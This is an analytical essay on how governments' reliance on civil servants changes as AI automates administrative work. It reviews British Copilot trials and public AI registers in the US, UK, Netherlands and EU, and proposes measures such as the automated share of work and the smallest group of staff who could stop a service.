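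The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences for three months, mostly to volunteers. To evaluate the trial, its researchers used diaries and interviews, and watched a small number of people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Copilot users were also slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The evaluation, published in 2025, found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. But measuring productivity was not one of its main aims, and it collected little data on the question, so it could have missed a real gain.

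In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions published results from a trial of Copilot with about 3,500 licences. It surveyed staff with and without Copilot, and estimated that the tool saved users 19 minutes a day. That is about a quarter less than in the largest trial, possibly because the department used a comparison group or because its staff did different work.

All these trials began in 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The trials also tested assistants that work alongside an official, so they cannot show what would happen if an AI agent took over the whole case. Britain had about 550,000 civil servants in March 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, so the assistants had not visibly reduced staff numbers by then.

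### Four combinations of headcount and automation

A government's payroll can grow or shrink whether or not the government has automated much of its work. Suppose a government has 10,000 employees but its work requires only 6,000 of them. It could install software that does the work of 2,000 people. Separately, it could hire 500 people it has no work for, or lose 2,000 of its existing employees.

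| Headcount | Real automation? | Employees afterwards | Employees the work requires | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Yes | 10,500 | 4,000 | The UAE, if its plan succeeds and it keeps hiring |
| Rising | No | 10,500 | 6,000 | The United Kingdom up to March 2025 |
| Falling | Yes | 8,000 | 4,000 | None of these three countries |
| Falling | No | 8,000 | 6,000 | The United States since January 2025 |

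A government with 10,500 employees can therefore need fewer of them than one with 8,000. These examples only roughly match real governments. The 500 new employees in the example have nothing to do, for instance, whereas British civil servants who joined in 2024 may have had plenty.

When people talk about AI replacing officials, they usually have in mind a case where headcount falls as work is automated. A tax-funded government has the strongest reason to aim for this, because its residents pay for every clerk it no longer needs. The cuts may still take years, since most governments find it easier to leave posts empty when people retire than to dismiss anyone.

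In the example, the American government still has 8,000 people for work that requires 6,000, but whether they can do it depends on who left. An offer of paid leave appeals most to people who can easily find another job, and they are likely to include specialists the government needs. Someone with nothing to do and no other prospects has good reason to stay. If 1,500 of the 2,000 who left had been doing necessary work, the government would have to retrain idle employees to replace them or leave some of the work undone. Functional jobs can therefore lose staff first even where no software is involved.

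### Why surplus jobs may outlast functional ones

Software can replace employees only by doing their tasks, and some public employees have none. A ruler might, for example, give a tribal leader's son a culture ministry job with no duties to keep the father loyal. The ruler could already save that salary by dismissing the son, and an AI agent that issues building permits does not change the reason for employing him.

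Once an AI agent can do a permit clerk's job, her government can dismiss her, leave the post empty when she retires, or keep paying her. A Gulf monarchy would probably keep her on though it no longer needed her work, because Gulf rulers have seldom risked taking salaries away from citizens.

Foreign employees have much less protection than citizens. A permit office might employ six foreigners to process applications and four citizens to decide the difficult cases, although one citizen would be enough. If an AI agent takes over the processing, the government can let the foreigners' contracts run out and keep all four citizens. The share of citizens on the payroll would rise from 40% to 100%, which would look like a successful policy of hiring nationals even though the office would still need only one citizen.

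Automation could also make surplus jobs harder to keep. *Dubai government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (The National, 2026) reports that Dubai announced a system in August 2026 to assess staff productivity across 32 government entities. The system might identify people with little to do, although their managers usually know already and have chosen not to act. Automation may have a greater effect on how employees see their jobs. If part of the appeal of a public job is that it doesn't feel like a handout, the job loses some of that appeal when everyone in the office can see an AI agent doing the work. A ruler might then get more goodwill by paying citizens to take private jobs, as the Emirati government already does through Nafis.

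The bargaining power that clerks lose may pass to whoever maintains the AI agents. Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services are among nine companies that will help train Emirati federal employees, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). The Emirati strategy would keep at least 90% of agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure, which should make it harder for any supplier to switch them off. But if the engineers who maintain these systems are foreigners or work for a private firm, citizens will not gain the bargaining power that the permit clerks used to have.

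## What should be measured instead of headcount?

A government that moves its licence decisions onto software can keep all its clerks, so its headcount won't show that it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other indicators that might. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For the state, they list the complexity of legislation, "the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation, and security apparatuses", and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

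A "role" is harder to measure than the economic indicators because it has no unit. Major corporate decisions, for example, could be counted, given a rule for which ones are major. AI has a role in a ministry where it drafts letters for clerks to correct and in one where it decides every benefit claim, but only the second could do without its clerks. Kulveit and colleagues give no method for telling such cases apart, and they list the difference between AI that helps people and AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. They also leave out routine administration, where a large share of public employees work.

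The five measures below are proposals. They adapt existing ideas, but their exact definitions are new and nobody has tested them on a real office. Two draw on Kulveit and colleagues. The automated share applies their count of AI-made decisions to government offices, and spending on AI relative to the wage bill is a rough counterpart to AI's share of GDP. Human hours per thousand cases inverts a staffing norm. The smallest group that could stop a service resembles the "bus factor" in software development, the number of people whose sudden loss would stall a project. Emergency planners already set targets for restoring failed computer systems, and the time needed to restore a service by hand extends that idea to staff.

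### The automated share

The automated share is the fraction of administrative work that an office completes without a person acting on the case, weighted by the hours the work used to take. For each type of task, let *n* be the number the office completes in a year, *a* the number it completes with nobody acting on them, and *h* the staff hours that one such task took before automation. Adding up over all types of task,

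automated share = Σ(*a* × *h*) / Σ(*n* × *h*)

Weighting tasks by the hours they take makes a large difference. Suppose a town office handles 9,000 changes of address a year, which take staff six minutes each, and 1,000 appeals, which take five hours each. If software takes over the address changes, it handles 90% of the tasks but replaces only about 15% of the staff hours (900 of 5,900). Abu Dhabi's figure of 95% is a share of requests, not of hours.

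Case-management software usually logs who or what took each step, so an office can count *a* and *n* from its own records. The old hours have to come from a time study, which the office should do early, while clerks still do the tasks. The automated share will be too high if clerks worked slowly during the study on tasks that software later took over, or if the count includes cases that the software closed wrongly. If a clerk later spends three hours sorting out a complaint about a case, that case should not count as automated.

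### Human hours per thousand cases

This measure is

1,000 × (staff hours spent on cases) / (cases completed)

The hours should include those worked by supervisors, contractors and the engineers who keep the software running. They can come from timesheets or the same logs as the automated share, but not from attendance records. If attendance records were used, a surplus clerk who sits idle at his desk for seven hours would add seven hours to the total, so the measure would rise with patronage hiring, as headcount does.

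Hours per case can also fall because the office has passed work to the public, for example by making applicants type in details that a clerk used to enter. An office that spends half as long on each case still needs all its staff if the number of cases doubles. To convert hours per case into a number of functional jobs, a researcher would therefore also need the number of cases, as in the World Health Organization's method for clinics.

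### The smallest group that could stop the service

A researcher has to begin by deciding what counts as stopping. One reasonable rule is that the office completes less than half its normal work for at least a week. If *m* people are able to do an essential step, and the office needs at least *r* of them to stay above that level, then *m* − *r* + 1 of them would have to refuse. When a service consists of several essential steps, the easiest one to block sets the answer:

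smallest group = the lowest value of (*m* − *r* + 1) for any step

Suppose every application must pass through an office that needs six of its ten clerks, and through a database that any two of three administrators can run. Five clerks would have to refuse to work to stop the applications, but two administrators would be enough, so the smallest group that could stop them is two people.

The number of people a public service depends on can be very small, even without AI. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), British guidance for public bodies that use algorithms, describes a fictional council that allocates school places with a complex set of spreadsheets. The process relies heavily on one employee's knowledge and might not survive that person's departure, which is partly why the council buys an algorithm.

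Duty rosters, lists of who holds passwords or signing authority, and emergency exercises could show the smallest number of officials needed to stop a service. A lower number does not mean that officials have less power. If five people can stop a service that once took a hundred to stop, each of the five has far more leverage than before, though a government can also buy off or replace five people more easily. If no group of officials could stop the service, there is no number to report, and officials have lost that kind of leverage.

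### The time needed to restore the service by hand

If the AI system failed or its supplier withdrew it, people would have to take over. Let *c*(*t*) be the amount of work they complete in week *t* after the failure, and *c*₀ the normal weekly amount. The restoration time is the first *t* at which

*c*(*t*) ≥ *c*₀

An office can find out how long its staff would need to resume the work without software by switching the software off for one district and timing the recovery. If that is too risky, it can estimate the time from how many people still know the work and how long it takes to train others. A drill in a quiet week, with everybody working late, would underestimate the recovery time.

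A short restoration time shows that the government could manage without the software, but not that it needs its officials today, since surplus employees who remember the old procedures would also shorten the time. A long restoration time shows that the skills are gone and that whoever controls the software is in a strong position.

### Spending on AI relative to the wage bill

The ratio is yearly spending on AI systems, including licences, computing and outside contractors, divided by the yearly wage bill. Both figures should be in the accounts, so it is the easiest of the five to calculate, but also the least informative. AI may become cheaper while it does more work. Much of it is built into ordinary office software and has no separate price. A government that hires surplus staff lowers the ratio without using less AI.

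The definition of the wage bill matters too. In Kuwait, AI spending equal to 5% of the narrow wage bill would be only 3% of the broad one.

### A licensing office over three years

An invented licensing office receives the same applications every year. The table shows how long they took before the office automated anything.

| Type of application | Applications a year | Hours each | Total hours |
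|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 |
| New licences | 30,000 | 4 | 120,000 |
| Complex cases | 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | | **300,000** |

In the first year, simple software decides half the renewals. In the second, a new AI system decides all renewals and all new licences, and in the third it also decides 6,250 of the complex cases. The office dismisses nobody and hires ten more people.

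| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 250 | 255 | 260 |
| Automated share | 10% | 60% | 85% |
| Human hours per thousand cases | 2,800 | 1,350 | 650 |
| Smallest group that could stop the service | 116 case officers | 6 engineers | 4 engineers |
| Time needed to restore the service by hand | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Spending on AI relative to the wage bill | 2% | 15% | 10% |

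In the first year, automated renewals account for 30,000 of the 300,000 hours of work. By the third year, the software does work that would once have taken 255,000 hours. Measured by applications instead of hours, the automated share would rise from 30% to 96%, with nearly all of the increase in the second year.

Staff spend 270,000 hours in the first year on the applications that the software leaves to them, and 45,000 in the third. Maintaining the software and checking its work take another 10,000 hours in the first year and 20,000 in the third. The total falls from 280,000 hours to 65,000, or from 175 functional jobs to about 41 if each employee works 1,600 hours a year. The office's need for labour drops by 77% while its headcount rises by 4%.

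In the first year the office has 190 trained case officers. Its simple software can run for months without attention, so 75 officers could still complete half the office's normal work. Output would fall below half only if at least 116 officers refused to work. In the second year, all the case officers could walk out and the office would still complete 60% of its work. But the new system needs at least four of its nine engineers every day, so six could stop it by refusing to work. A year later it needs three of its six engineers, so four could stop it.

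Doing everything by hand would take 188 trained officers. The office has enough of them in the first year. By the second, only 90 are up to date with the rules, and their former colleagues need a three-week course. By the third, the office has 260 employees, but only 35 are up to date, and most of the people who would have to help them have never decided an application, so training takes six months.

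The spending ratio falls in the third year because the office has finished paying for installation, not because it relies less on AI. Human hours per thousand cases is the best single measure of labour dependence in this example, because it converts directly into functional jobs. But it does not show that four engineers now have more power over the office than a hundred case officers did. The smallest group is a better measure of that power.

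### Public registers of government AI

The lists that several governments publish of the AI systems they use are a possible source for these measures. The American list is the largest. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than double the 1,757 they reported for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

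Growth in the number of entries is a poor guide to the growth of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%. NASA alone therefore accounts for about a fifth of the official increase, but its use of AI seems unlikely to have grown more than twentyfold in a year. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the overall rise probably reflected both better reporting and new uses.

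The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that agencies may have to fill in. The fields cover an AI system's stage of development, outputs, supplier and expected benefits, but none records how many cases it completes alone, how many hours it saves or how many staff it replaces. An agency can report common uses, including drafting documents and summarising reports, once for all its offices. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory.

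The closest record of autonomy is the "high-impact" label, which covers systems whose output is the principal basis for certain important decisions. Agencies gave it to 445 uses in 2025. But Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged under the previous year's broader rules and no longer flagged. In more than half of these cases, the reason agencies gave was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An agency can reach that conclusion by having an official approve each result. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in full use lacked some of the required information about risks.

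Britain has far fewer records, partly because it requires them only for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting it. The total rose from 59 in May 2025 (Data in Government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). The scope leaves out much back-office work. For example, a tool that converts old handwritten documents into text for an archive would not normally need a record, even though it might replace many typists.

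The British records are nevertheless the most useful of these for measuring dependence. They describe in words how people review the tool's decisions, how often the body uses it, and how staff did the work before. The fictional council reports making about 3,000 school allocations a year and saving five employees four weeks' work each. At 37 hours a week, that is 740 hours, or about 247 per thousand allocations. A real record might not allow this calculation, because no field requires a body to state the hours it has saved.

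The Dutch Algorithm Register had 1,450 descriptions of algorithms on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to its *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69, many smaller municipalities had published only one or two, and others had joined without publishing any. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the government's promise of a complete register by 2025 unattainable.

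The Dutch form has a field for human intervention, where organisations should state if nobody intervenes. This is close to what the automated share requires. But the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) explains that no field was legally compulsory, and none is for the number of staff replaced. Its advice on weighing advantages and disadvantages does suggest, for a car that scans parked vehicles, mentioning that the staff it saves can do other work.

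The European Union's AI Act provides for a central database of high-risk systems, but there seems to be no published count of its entries. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law has delayed most requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have until August 2030, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The start date for registration is less clear. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* carries a report that this date appears to have moved to late 2027, although lawmakers did not postpone the separate article that requires registration.

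The Act's list of what to enter covers a system's purpose, its operating logic and whether it is in service, but not the staff or hours it replaces. The instructions for use, which most providers have to upload, should describe how people can oversee the system, but don't have to include how often people do so.

| Register | Entries | Does it record autonomy? | Does it record staff replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
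| United States | 3,611 for 2025 | Only indirectly, through the "high-impact" label | No |
| United Kingdom | 125 in April 2026 | In words | Not as a required field |
| Netherlands | 1,450 in June 2026 | In words, if the organisation fills in the field | No |
| European Union | No published count | Only through the instructions for use | No |

These registers count systems without measuring how much work they do, so they don't show how far a state depends on labour. The invented licensing office would declare one system every year, even as its automated share rose from 10% to 85%. A government could even shorten its list by replacing fifty small tools with a single agent that did more work than all of them combined. If each entry also gave the number of cases completed in a year, the number completed without any staff action, and the staff hours per case before and after the system was introduced,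 anyone could calculate the automated share and the human hours per thousand cases.

### Inflated figures and rubber stamps

Agencies will exaggerate how much of their work is automated if their superiors judge them on how fast they adopt AI, as the UAE's prime minister plans to judge his ministers. An agency could split one automated step into several, or count a case as automated even though an official corrected it afterwards.

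Inflated claims are easier to catch when an agency has to publish several measures. Suppose the licensing office had claimed an automated share of 85% in its first year. Its staff should then have needed about 450 hours per thousand cases, plus some time for maintaining the software, but they would have recorded 2,800 on their timesheets. An auditor could also trace a random sample of cases through the logs. With 200 cases, chosen so that longer tasks were more likely to be included, the estimate would usually be within seven percentage points of the true share. Neither check is much use if the auditor works for the minister who set the target.

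The opposite error, which is harder to detect, occurs when an office keeps a person in every case but still lets the software decide. For example, an official who approves 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day would have 63 seconds for each, yet the automated share would be zero because she acts on every case. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar at the top of government, where politicians might formally decide while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is.

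One remedy is to publish a second automated share that counts decisions as automated if an official approved them without any real review. To find these, auditors could look at how long officials spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. A low rate of overruling may only mean that the software is good, so auditors could also plant some wrong recommendations. If an official approves nearly all of these too, she isn't reviewing the cases.

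An official who approves 400 cases a day still has some leverage if the law requires her signature, because she can hold them up by refusing to sign, whether or not she reads them. The smallest-group measure would count her. But her power depends on the law rather than on the state's need for her work. Almost anybody could replace her, since the job takes no knowledge of the cases, and the government could abolish the requirement.

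### Engineers and suppliers

Automation may move a state's dependence instead of ending it. A ministry that no longer needs 130 clerks may be unable to function without a few engineers or a software company abroad. More than half of the entries in the 2025 US inventory do not include how the agency obtained the system. Among systems in full use for which this is known, Brookings found that contractors had helped to build 72%. For projects not yet in use, the split between contractors and agency staff was about even. Agencies may be building more for themselves, or they may find it hard to get a system into service without outside help.

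A state that depends on a supplier instead of its citizens' work has a reason to pay the company's invoices, but loses a reason to build schools. If the company is domestic, a few citizens gain a great deal of leverage, but their interests may differ from those of the clerks the company replaced.

Researchers should therefore separately calculate the smallest group of citizens that could stop the service. In the third year, the licensing office needs three of its six engineers. If four of the six were foreign contractors, the system would keep running even if both citizens refused to work, so no group of citizens in the office could stop the service. The state would still depend heavily on the people who run it. The restoration time helps show how strong the supplier's position is. A company can ask for a much higher price if it knows the office would need six months to manage without it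 than if clerks could replace its software in two days.

### States that publish nothing

Governments that use public jobs to keep citizens quiet are unlikely to publish these measures. Even fairly open governments keep some of the most important uses of AI secret. The American inventory leaves out defence and intelligence. In the EU, AI systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will be listed in a part of the database that only the European Commission and national authorities can see, according to Secure Privacy's *Register high-risk AI systems EU AI Act*. Yet security is one of the areas Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor.

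Outsiders can still learn something about offices that deal with the public, for example by asking permit applicants to record when they applied and when they got an answer. If an office grants applications within 20 seconds at three in the morning, probably nobody is looking at them. A slow answer is weaker evidence that a person reviewed the application, because an office can delay an automatic decision. An outage would be more revealing. If permits stop whenever the software fails and don't resume until it is repaired, the office has no working manual fallback.

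Tenders and job advertisements would show what a government buys and which skills it is looking for. Governments that want to be known for their technology also publish figures voluntarily, as Abu Dhabi did when it announced how many hours AI had freed. None of these sources works for a secret police force, so the objection still holds for such offices.

### Elections and courts

In a country where elections and courts work, automating licences may not reduce citizens' influence, because they can still vote out a government that treats applicants badly and challenge a wrong refusal before a judge. They may even be better off, since a decision made by software that applies published rules and logs each step can be easier to challenge than one made by a clerk who loses files. On this view, the share of licensing that is automated measures efficiency and has little to do with power.

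Elections may depend partly on the state's need for its people. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, finds that rulers had practical reasons to share power. They needed large armies, and European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, who could bargain for more than their predecessors. Von Knebel argues that if AI reduces the need for both soldiers and workers, democracies could lose much of what has sustained them.

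This is a reason for concern, but the evidence is indirect. Von Knebel acknowledges that schooling took decades to pay off and that any one factory owner gained little from it, so employers' need for skilled workers may not explain much. The argument also concerns a country's whole workforce and its army, so a state could automate every licensing office and still need soldiers, nurses and taxpayers. Citizens who already have the vote can also use it to protect their right to vote, whatever led rulers to grant it.

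The objection is therefore probably right about a single office in a working democracy, and for some years perhaps about a whole civil service. It is weaker where elections and courts depend on officials to count votes and carry out judgments against the government. If software under the government's control did both, citizens would have the same legal rights, but no official could refuse an order to ignore those rights. The objection hardly applies in a Gulf monarchy, where voters can't replace the ruler.
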